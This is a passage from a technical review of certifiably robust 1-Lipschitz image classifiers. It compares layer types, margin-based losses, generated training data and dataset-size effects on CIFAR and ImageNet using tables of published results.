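The loss and the generated images changed for all layers at once, and either could have narrowed the differences between layers or changed their order. The optimizer, the shared dense layers and the lack of separate tuning could have done the same. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time, for example by training LiResNet with Cayley and SLL layers, both with and without the generated images. Until someone does this, the reversal mainly shows that a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers by performance for much the same reason, since the best choice depends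 on memory, computing budget, architecture and radius.

### SOC, LOT and BRO at equal depth

The LipConvNets that Lai and colleagues timed allow a fairer comparison of SOC, LOT and BRO, because each network had ten convolutions. All were trained for 200 epochs with the logit annealing loss, and BRO used the fewest parameters. The table gives the CRA at 36/255 for three initial channel counts. A dash marks a network that ran out of memory.

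| Layer | CIFAR-100: 32 | 48 | 64 | Tiny ImageNet: 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 34.7 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| LOT | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| BRO | 35.4 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

LOT beats SOC wherever LOT fits into memory, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. SOC beat LOT in LiResNet, so this result supports the view that the shortened backbone held LOT back there. LOT also beat SOC on CIFAR-10 in the equal-time comparison, at the two sizes where LOT had time for enough epochs. SOC also came last in LipConvNet with the loss that earlier papers had used for this design, so its last place does not depend on the new loss.

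BRO and LOT are nearly level in the narrowest network. On Tiny ImageNet, BRO is 0.2 points ahead at 36/255, but LOT is ahead by 0.5 at 72/255 and by 0.8 in clean accuracy. BRO moves slightly ahead as the network gets wider, and its lead on CIFAR-100 reaches 0.6 points with 64 channels. These results again have no error bars, so the steady pattern across widths is better evidence than any single difference.

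Giving each layer equal training time would favour BRO more. At the measured speeds, 200 epochs of the widest CIFAR-100 network take about 17 hours with LOT, 3.6 with BRO and 3 with SOC. LOT therefore takes more than five times as long to train as SOC for a lead of 0.6 points, while BRO takes about a fifth longer than SOC for a lead of 1.2 points.

Lai and colleagues report results for other depths with BRO only. Each cell below gives the CRA at 36/255 for 32, 48 and 64 initial channels.

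| Convolutions | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.1 / 35.8 / 36.2 | 27.5 / 27.8 / 28.3 |
| 10 | 35.4 / 36.2 / 36.7 | 28.1 / 28.1 / 28.4 |
| 15 | 35.5 / 36.5 / 36.6 | 27.7 / 28.0 / 28.7 |
| 20 | 35.7 / 36.1 / 36.5 | 27.2 / 27.9 / 28.0 |

Width matters more than depth here. On CIFAR-100, doubling the number of channels adds 0.8 to 1.3 points, while going from five to twenty convolutions adds 0.3 to 0.6. On Tiny ImageNet, the networks with twenty convolutions do slightly worse than those with ten. If LiResNet behaves similarly, halving Cayley's backbone reduced its accuracy only slightly. This inference is less certain for LOT, because its backbone of two convolutions is shallower than any network in this table.

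### How many columns BRO needs

BRO has the widest choice of reflections when its parameter matrix has half as many columns as the layer has channels. Each column adds one direction that the layer reverses, so a layer with few columns can only make reflections that change little. Beyond the halfway point, more columns narrow the choice, because in a dense layer, reversing three quarters of the directions is the same as reversing the other quarter and then changing the sign of the whole output.

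Lai and colleagues varied this number in two BRONets with six backbone layers, apparently without generated images. These are the CIFAR-100 scores for the 512-channel network.

| Columns per channel | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 28.6 | 20.3 |
| 1/4 | 54.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.3 |
| 1/2 | 54.1 | 39.7 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| 3/4 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 27.9 | 18.9 |

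The paper's claim that one half gives the best results is true only of clean accuracy. One half has the lowest certified accuracy of the four settings at all three radii, and the same holds in the network with 256 channels. One eighth, the fastest setting, is 1.7 points better than one half at a radius of 108/255.

The BRO network in the seven-layer comparison used a parameter matrix with half as many columns as rows. With fewer columns, it might have done better on CIFAR-100 at radius 108/255, the only radius where it fell to fourth place. But the flexibility of additional columns may help more when generated images are available for training, which Lai and colleagues did not test.

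## What the loss contributes

The LiResNet comparison used one loss for all seven layer types, so it cannot show how much the loss adds. Cross-entropy, the default loss for training classifiers, gives correct certificates in a 1-Lipschitz network because the guarantee depends only on the layers, but the certificates are often small. Brau and colleagues note that a known Lipschitz constant is of little practical use unless training also makes the margins large.

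Cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_t,\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $t$ is the true class. With two classes, $p_t$ depends only on the margin $M$, and the loss falls at a rate of $1-p_t=1/(1+e^{M})$ as the margin grows. This rate is the push towards a larger margin on one image. It is close to 1 for a badly misclassified image, 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.12 at a margin of 2.

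Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that once the loss is small, its gradient hardly increases the margin, even if the network has the capacity for larger margins. An ordinary network can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that such a network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this because its slope is limited. A larger margin on one image can therefore mean a smaller margin on another, and the loss determines which images take priority.

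### Offset and temperature

Prach and Lampert trained their AOL networks with a modified cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L=-T\log p_t,\qquad p=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s-u\,y}{T}\right).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, $u$ is the offset and $T$ the temperature. Because of the offset, a correct prediction counts as wrong until its margin exceeds $u$. With two classes, the push becomes

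$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(M-u)/T}} .$$

With an offset of 0.2, the margin required at a radius of 36/255, the push at a margin of 0.3 is $1/(1+e^{0.4})\approx0.40$ for a temperature of 0.25 and $1/(1+e^{0.1})\approx0.48$ for a temperature of 1. At a margin of 1.0, it falls to about 0.04 and 0.31, respectively. The loss therefore almost stops enlarging the margin at the lower temperature, while at the higher one the push is still about two thirds of its value at a margin of 0.3.

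A high temperature therefore raises CRA at large radii, but it lowers clean accuracy because mistakes get less priority. At the low temperature, an image misclassified by 0.3 receives a push of 0.88, which is 22 times the push on an image with a margin of 1.0. At the high temperature, the push on the misclassified image is 0.62, only twice that on the other image.

For two classes, Béthune and colleagues show that the best 1-Lipschitz classifier approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data as the temperature falls towards zero. As the temperature rises, the loss becomes linear in the margin, so its gradient with respect to the margin is the same for every image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Training then maximizes the average margin, and they prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even if the two classes do not overlap.

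### Losses that use the certificate directly

Certificate regularization, which Singla and colleagues introduced, subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\gamma\,\frac{\max(M,0)}{\sqrt2}.$$

This term adds a constant push of $\gamma/\sqrt2$ toward a larger margin for every correctly classified image, however large its margin is. Singla and colleagues first tried the term without the cut-off at zero, but it then penalized misclassified images so strongly that the certificates of the correctly classified ones stayed small.

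Lai and colleagues object that the cut-off makes the gradient jump. With two classes and $\gamma=0.5$, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin rises from 0.50 to 0.85 as soon as an image is classified correctly. They also write that the gradient grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1, but this is true only of the gradient with respect to the probability. With respect to the margin, the added gradient stays at 0.35 however large the margin becomes. This is the more serious weakness, because training keeps enlarging margins that are already large.

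GloRo, the method behind the first losses of the LiResNet family, adds an extra class to the network's output. If $j$ is the predicted class and $\varepsilon$ the target radius, the score of the extra class is

$$s_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\big(s_i+\varepsilon L_{ij}\big),$$

where $L_{ij}$ bounds how fast the difference between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, $L_{ij}=\sqrt2$. The prediction has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when its score is above $s_\bot$. For a margin of 0.30 and a radius of 36/255, the extra class scores 0.20 more than the runner-up and 0.10 less than the winner. Cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then favours predictions that are both correct and certified.

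The extra class represents only the closest rival. EMMA, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), covers adversarial examples from every class at once by raising all the wrong scores:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{EMMA}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t}+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{s_i+\varepsilon_iL_{ti}}} .$$

Training adjusts the amounts $\varepsilon_i$, up to the target radius. If they were fixed at $\varepsilon$ in a 1-Lipschitz network, EMMA would equal cross-entropy with an offset of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ and a temperature of 1, because raising all the wrong scores has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the true one by the same amount.

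Logit annealing, the loss of Lai and colleagues, keeps the offset and temperature of Prach and Lampert but multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks as an image becomes easier:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LA}}=-T\,(1-p_t)^{\beta}\log p_t .$$

The usual settings are an offset of 2, a temperature of 0.75 and $\beta=5$. The argument for the factor is that a small Lipschitz constant limits how complex a function the network can represent. The network therefore can't achieve large margins on all the training images, so it is better to stop enlarging margins that are already adequate. In line with this, Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2.0, even when they increased $\gamma$ in certificate regularization.

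The next table gives the push for two classes at three margins.

| Loss | Margin 0.3 | Margin 1.0 | Margin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Offset 1.41, temperature 0.25 (AOL) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Certificate regularization, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
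| Logit annealing, usual settings | 1.23 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

How much the values fall along each row matters more than their overall level, since changing the learning rate can largely make up for a difference in level. Without the annealing factor, the last row would be 0.91, 0.79 and 0.50, so the factor mainly removes the gradient on images with large margins.

### How much of AOL's profile comes from its loss

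In the published CIFAR-10 results, AOL Large had low clean accuracy (71.6%) but a CRA of 49.0% at radius 108/255, 16 points higher than CPL XL's. In the equal-time comparison, where all layers were trained with the same loss, AOL's results did not stand out.

The published AOL networks used an offset of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, the margin required for a radius of 1, and a temperature of 0.25. Prach and Lampert also trained the smallest of their three networks with other values:

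| Offset | Temperature | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | CRA 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.35 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.41 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 5.66 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 22.6 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The ablation changes the offset and temperature together, so it cannot separate their effects. Apart from a constant factor, multiplying both by four is equivalent to keeping the original loss and dividing all the network's scores by four. Each row therefore requires margins four times as large as those in the row above.

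With an offset of 0.35, AOL's scores are close to those of CPL XL, which reached 78.5% clean accuracy and a CRA of 64.4%, 48.0% and 33.0% at the first three radii. The two networks tie at 108/255, which eliminates the 16-point gap. Raising the offset from 0.35 to 1.41 increases AOL's CRA at this radius by 14.9 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 7.0 points, almost exactly the difference in clean accuracy between CPL XL and AOL Large. The loss can therefore explain almost all of the difference between the two published results. The remaining differences of about a point could come from the layer, but the networks also differ in size and architecture.

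The same explanation fits SLL, which was also trained with an offset. Among the networks in the published list trained without generated data, SLL X-Large is the only other one that combines low clean accuracy with a high CRA at 108/255.

### Gains with the layer held fixed

Singla and colleagues tested certificate regularization on SOC networks with 5 to 40 convolutions. Their headline gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.81 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255, of which the regularization contributed 4.37 and a new activation function 1.44. Across the eight depths, the regularization added 4.3 to 5.1 points at 108/255 but only 0.3 to 1.1 at 36/255.

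They also varied $\gamma$ on the network with five convolutions, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that they had held out from training:

| $\gamma$ | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 42.8 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 75.6 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 28.0 |
| 0.25 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 45.4 | 31.9 |
| 0.75 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 33.4 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 34.6 |

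Over the whole range, CRA rises by 7.7 points at a radius of 108/255 and by 0.6 points at 36/255, while clean accuracy falls by 2.0 points. The paper reports the value used for its main results as 0.1 in some places and 0.5 in others, but the gains are consistent with 0.5.

EMMA's contribution is harder to isolate because *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* credits its improvements to EMMA and the LiResNet architecture together. Lai and colleagues built on this setup, so their LiResNet results show what logit annealing adds to a loss that already enforces a margin.

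The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, of changing only the loss. The SOC rows are averages over the eight depths, and the BRO rows come from a LipConvNet with ten convolutions.

| Layer or network | Dataset | Change of loss | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | CIFAR-10 | certificate regularization added | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.7 |
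| SOC | CIFAR-100 | certificate regularization added | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| BRO | CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy to logit annealing | −0.6 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| BRO | CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy to logit annealing | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| BRO | Tiny ImageNet | cross-entropy to logit annealing | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| LiResNet, generated data | CIFAR-10 | logit annealing added | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
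| LiResNet, generated data | CIFAR-100 | logit annealing added | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| LiResNet | ImageNet | logit annealing added | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the gains grow with the radius, and clean accuracy falls slightly. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, logit annealing raises every score, including clean accuracy, so it does more than trade accuracy for larger margins on these datasets. Most of these figures probably come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

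Lai and colleagues also replaced certificate regularization with logit annealing in SOC, LOT and BRO networks of several widths. CRA at 36/255 rose by up to 1.1 points in 15 of 16 cases and stayed the same in the other, and the ranking of the layers at that radius did not change. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization gave the widest spread of radii, as one would expect, because it keeps rewarding larger margins even when they are already large.

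It is less clear that the annealing factor itself is responsible. In a LipConvNet on CIFAR-100, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 7 changed CRA at 36/255 by only 0.2 points and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. The test did not include $\beta=0$, which would have left only the offset and temperature. These two may well account for most of the gain over plain cross-entropy.

### The same network at six temperatures

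Béthune and colleagues varied only the temperature, in a small convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters. They multiply the scores by a number $\tau$ instead of dividing them by $T$, so a high $\tau$ corresponds to a low temperature. The table converts their CIFAR-10 results to the convention used above. The last column gives the accuracy at a radius of 108/255 under PGD, a gradient-based search for adversarial examples.

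| Temperature | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | Under attack, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 0.25 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

The best temperature is 0.125 for clean accuracy, 0.5 at 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 2 at 108/255. All the scores are low, partly because the training used no data augmentation. In another experiment, a small 1-Lipschitz network with basic augmentation and a well-chosen loss reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature of 1 partly explains why people believe 1-Lipschitz networks are inaccurate.

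This seems to contradict Singla and colleagues, who found that plain cross-entropy leaves the margins too small. But the effect of a temperature of 1 depends on how the inputs are scaled. Multiplying the pixel values by four before the first layer makes the whole network up to four times as steep, which has much the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. Béthune and colleagues used pixel values between 0 and 1. Differences in input scaling, architecture or training could explain the disagreement.

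As the temperature rises from 0.125 to 1, CRA at 108/255 rises by 27 points, while accuracy under attack rises by less than 2. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might find more adversarial examples. Still, much of the gain in CRA seems to come from tighter certificates rather than from a much more robust network.

An experiment with random labels isolates this effect further. Béthune and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-100 training images to classes at random and trained the same network of three dense layers with two losses. One was cross-entropy with a temperature of 1/256. The other, HKR, combines the margin with a hinge term that penalizes margins below a chosen value $m$:

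$$\mathcal L_{\text{HKR}}=-M+\alpha\max(0,\,m-M).$$

Both networks memorized over 99% of the labels. On those training images, CRA at 36/255 was 38% with cross-entropy and 91% with HKR. The layers and the training accuracy were the same, so the loss caused the 53-point difference. Neither network could classify new images, so the experiment shows how strongly the loss affects certificates but not how much it improves a useful classifier.

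### Why one radius can mislead

Very different networks can have similar certified accuracy at 36/255. The AOL networks with offsets of 0.35 and 1.41 differ by only 0.4 points at that radius, but by 7.0 points in clean accuracy and 14.9 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

Comparing layers only at a larger radius can be more misleading. Prach and Lampert list a CRA at 108/255 of 47.1% for AOL Small and 35.5% for an SOC network with certificate regularization, which makes AOL seem the better layer by almost 12 points. With an offset of 0.35, AOL Small scores 33.0%, less than the SOC network, although its layers have not changed.

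Whether a loss improves CRA can depend on the radius. When Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to the smaller of their two BRONets on CIFAR-10, CRA rose by 0.8 points at 36/255 but fell by 2.0 points at 108/255.

Giving every layer the same loss removes the most obvious bias, but the loss may not suit them all equally. A layer that shrinks its input produces smaller margins, so the same offset is harder to reach than with an orthogonal layer. Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each layer but kept the offset fixed. A stricter comparison would tune the offset and temperature for each layer and radius, then compare the best scores.

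## What extra training data contributes

The three highest CIFAR-10 scores in the published list all come from networks trained partly on generated images. Without those images, the CRA of the best network at 36/255 drops from 78.1% to 69.2%. That is only 2.2 points above SOC with CRC, the best network in the list trained only on real images. The drop of almost 9 points is also much larger than the effect of swapping the layer type in LiResNet, which changed the score by at most two points.

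The idea of using generated images as extra training data comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it but gives no guarantee of robustness. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that images from generative models could make such networks harder to attack, even when those models were trained only on the original training set. Even unrealistic random images helped somewhat. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) then tried the method on networks with certificates.

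### Making, labelling and mixing the images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The studies below mostly use EDM (elucidating diffusion model), trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR images as the classifier, with no additional photographs. EDM takes a class as input, and that class becomes the label of the image it produces.

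Some generated images have the wrong label, so in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues scored every generated image with an ordinary classifier and discarded the 20% that fitted their labels worst. This filtering brings in some outside information, because the classifier had been pre-trained on 940 million other images.

Altstidl and colleagues kept each epoch at 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so the extra data did not lengthen training. Hu and colleagues instead combined 256 real images with 768 generated ones in each batch. They also tested other mixtures, always with the same network. The table gives the CRA at 36/255. IDDPM is an older diffusion model whose images resemble real ones less closely.

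| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1:0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | no | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | 0:1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Most of the gain comes from using generated images at all. The better generator adds 0.5 to 0.9 points. The filter adds 0.3 or 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and a little over a point on CIFAR-100, where wrong labels are more common because there are more classes. The outside information in the filter therefore accounts for little of the total gain. Generated images alone beat real images alone by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, but they do worse than any mixture of real and generated images made with the same generator and filter.

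### Gains when the number of images per epoch stays fixed

Altstidl and colleagues tested four published networks. LOT and an early LiResNet that lacked the dense layers added later certify against ℓ2 perturbations. SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net certify against perturbations that may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount.

The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, for SortNet, but it was measured against a weak baseline. This version of SortNet was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting. It scored 36.5% without generated images and 41.8% with them. SortNet with dropout had already reached 39.7% on real images alone, and the gain over that score is only about 2 points. The largest l2 gain was 5.03 points, for a medium-sized LOT network.

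The next table shows the CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 for the largest l2 networks, trained with and without 5 million generated images.

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 200 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| LOT | 400 | 64.5 | 68.7 |
| LOT | 600 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| LiResNet | 800 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| LiResNet | 1,600 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| LiResNet | 2,400 | 65.2 | 68.1 |

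Tripling the training time did not help either network when trained only on real images, but it added 1.6 points for LOT and 1.3 for LiResNet when they trained on generated images as well. The size of the generated set hardly mattered. After 600 epochs, LOT scored 68.9 with one million generated images and 69.0 with ten million. This is not very surprising, because the network processes only 21 million generated images in that time. It trains on each image from the smaller set about 21 times, and on each real image 180 times.

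The gain was larger for networks with a large generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on the training images and on the test images. More examples help most when a network has nearly memorized its training set but does much worse on new images. Consistent with this, dropout helped SortNet on real images but slightly lowered its best score when generated images were added, which suggests that the extra images had made dropout unnecessary.

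Altstidl and colleagues, who presented a later version of the study at NeurIPS as *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), see low certified accuracy as the main obstacle to practical use. The two LOT entries in the published list differ by 4.7 points. In this study, the same LOT network gained 4.7 points from generated images alone, so the data can account for the whole difference.

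### BRO and LiResNet with and without generated images

Lai and colleagues report much larger gains from generated images for their BRO network (68 million parameters) and for the later LiResNet (83 million). Each cell gives the score without generated images, then with them.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | CIFAR-10 | 81.6 / 87.2 | 70.6 / 78.3 | 57.2 / 67.4 | 42.5 / 54.5 |
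| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 81.0 / 87.0 | 69.8 / 78.1 | 56.3 / 66.1 | 42.9 / 53.1 |
| BRO | CIFAR-100 | 54.3 / 61.6 | 40.2 / 49.1 | 29.1 / 37.7 | 20.3 / 27.2 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 53.0 / 61.0 | 40.2 / 48.4 | 28.3 / 36.9 | 19.2 / 26.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adding generated training data raises BRO's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. The generated data improves clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every reported radius, whereas a higher offset or temperature usually enlarges margins but lowers clean accuracy.

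The runs with generated images also differed in batch size and weight decay. Runs on real images alone used batches of 256, while the others added 768 generated images to each batch. If an epoch still meant one pass through the real images, the network processed 160 million images in 800 epochs instead of 40 million. Lai and colleagues removed weight decay from the runs with generated images because it did not help there. The network, loss, learning rate and number of epochs stayed the same.

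More computation on the same real images would probably not have closed the gap, since tripling the number of epochs did not improve LOT or the early LiResNet. The effect of weight decay is unknown, but it would be surprising if it were several points. Most of the 7.7 points therefore seem to come from the extra data and the additional computation needed to learn from it.

The early LiResNet gained 2.9 points in the experiments with a fixed number of images per epoch, while the later one gained 8.3. Part of this difference could come from the later network processing four times as many images per update. It also has eight large dense layers, which could help it learn more from additional examples.

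### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when a network's certified accuracy keeps rising on the training images but stalls or falls on new ones. *LipNeXt* describes a likely case. The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores of LipNeXt networks of different sizes.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
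| 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On real images alone, quadrupling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and CRA at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6. *LipNeXt* attributes this drop to robust overfitting caused by the small dataset. With generated images, a further doubling of the parameters improved CRA at every radius.

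These test scores alone do not prove it. A lower offset also raises clean accuracy and reduces CRA at large radii, as AOL's results showed, so the larger network might simply have a different balance between the two. Increasing network size also does not always have this effect. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt was better at every radius on CIFAR-100, and BRONet improved at every radius on CIFAR-10 when it was enlarged from 37 to 68 million parameters.

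*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) provides more direct evidence because it also reports certified accuracy on the training set. A convolutional network with CPL layers reached a CRA of 93% at a radius of 36/255 on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 62% on the test images. Prach and Lampert then tried to make 1-Lipschitz networks overfit by using an offset of √2 and training for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. A dense network with AOL layers achieved almost perfect CRA on the training images even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on the test images at every radius.

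1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10 robustly if they train for long enough, but what they learn does not generalize well to new images. This qualifies the common view that these networks mainly struggle to fit their training data.

### About five points per doubling of the dataset

Prach and Lampert also measured how much the amount of data matters. They trained AOL and CPL networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the computation constant: a network with half the images trained for twice as many epochs. Each doubling of the dataset raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. In other words, for a dataset of $n$ images and a reference size $n_0$,

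$$\text{CRA}(n)\approx\text{CRA}(n_0)+5\log_2\frac{n}{n_0}.$$

The rule only holds in the middle of the range. CRA cannot fall much below the level of guessing or rise above 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. The flat lower end is visible on CIFAR-100 and the flat upper end on MNIST. More computation on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training went on.

Prach and Lampert suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that the logarithm arises because a prediction may depend on only a few similar training images. The $n$-th image added to a dataset has a chance of roughly $1/n$ of being among the most similar ones for a given test image. Adding up these chances from $n$ to $2n$ gives about 0.69 for any $n$, so each doubling adds the same number of useful images.

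Generated images raise certified accuracy much less than the rule would predict for real ones. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10, making the dataset 81 times as large. That is 6.3 doublings, and the rule would put BRO's CRA at an impossible 102%. The actual gain was 7.7 points, which the rule would predict from about three times as many real images. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy kept rising as they added up to a million generated images, but that the gains eventually diminished if the network stayed the same size. The lower quality of generated images may also limit the gains.

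### Why robust classification needs so many images

Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is not. Each input is a list of numbers. All but the last are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last number repeats the label at a tiny scale. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last number, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule from examples. If the list is long enough that the training set covers at most 1 in 64 combinations, any learning method can only guess on the others, and its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

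CIFAR-10 is less extreme but has a similar property. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of 3,072 components left only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of about 9%, no better than guessing. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore can't use the faint patterns that help ordinary networks so much, and has to learn from stronger patterns that generalize less easily.

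In their *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues argue instead that generated images help because they are easier on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers and more on a robust boundary between the classes. They report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. This may well contribute, but it cannot explain why networks trained on a random half of the real CIFAR-10 images score about 5 points lower, since that half is no harder than the whole. The number of examples must also matter.

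### Whether more data changes the order of the layers

In experiments by Altstidl and colleagues, training with generated images reversed the order of the two l2 networks on CIFAR-10. The best LiResNet led the best LOT network by 65.2 to 64.5 when trained on real images, but LOT led by 69.1 to 68.1 with generated images. On CIFAR-100, LiResNet stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 3.5 to 2.3 points.

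These were complete systems with different architectures and losses, so the reversal is weak evidence about the layers themselves. Lai and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. Their BRO and regularized networks tied both with and without generated images, but they report the other five backbones only with generated images. Extra data has raised the scores of every l2 network tested, but no experiment has shown that it changes the ranking of layer types within one network.

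Extra training data could still change how the layers rank. LOT's best score rose by 1.6 points more than LiResNet's, and a difference that large between two layers would reverse most of the gaps in the LiResNet comparison.

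## ImageNet results and the part played by network design and size

The evidence on the full ImageNet dataset comes mainly from four papers, and none of them compares many layer types under an equal budget. Each tests a complete system with its own layers, loss, design and size. The closest to a layer comparison is an ablation in which Lai and colleagues put BRO layers into one network and gained half a point of CRA at 36/255, a smaller difference than those made by size, training data and design.

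None of these papers includes the full comparison, partly because of memory limits. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports that Cayley, BCOP and SOC do not easily fit into memory with images of 224 × 224 pixels. AOC would be a good candidate for the comparison because it adds little training overhead with large batches.

### LiResNet and its two successors

An ordinary residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network of two or three layers. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, the usual bound for the block is $1+K$. The block's true constant reaches this bound only if, for some pair of inputs, the outputs of $g$ differ in exactly the same direction as the inputs. If $g$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees and keeps its length, the block stretches vectors by √2, while the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the true factor is 64 and the bound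 is 4,096, so the certificates would be 64 times too small.

LiResNet avoids this by using a single convolution for $g$, with no activation inside the block:

$$r(x)=x+\text{Conv}(x).$$

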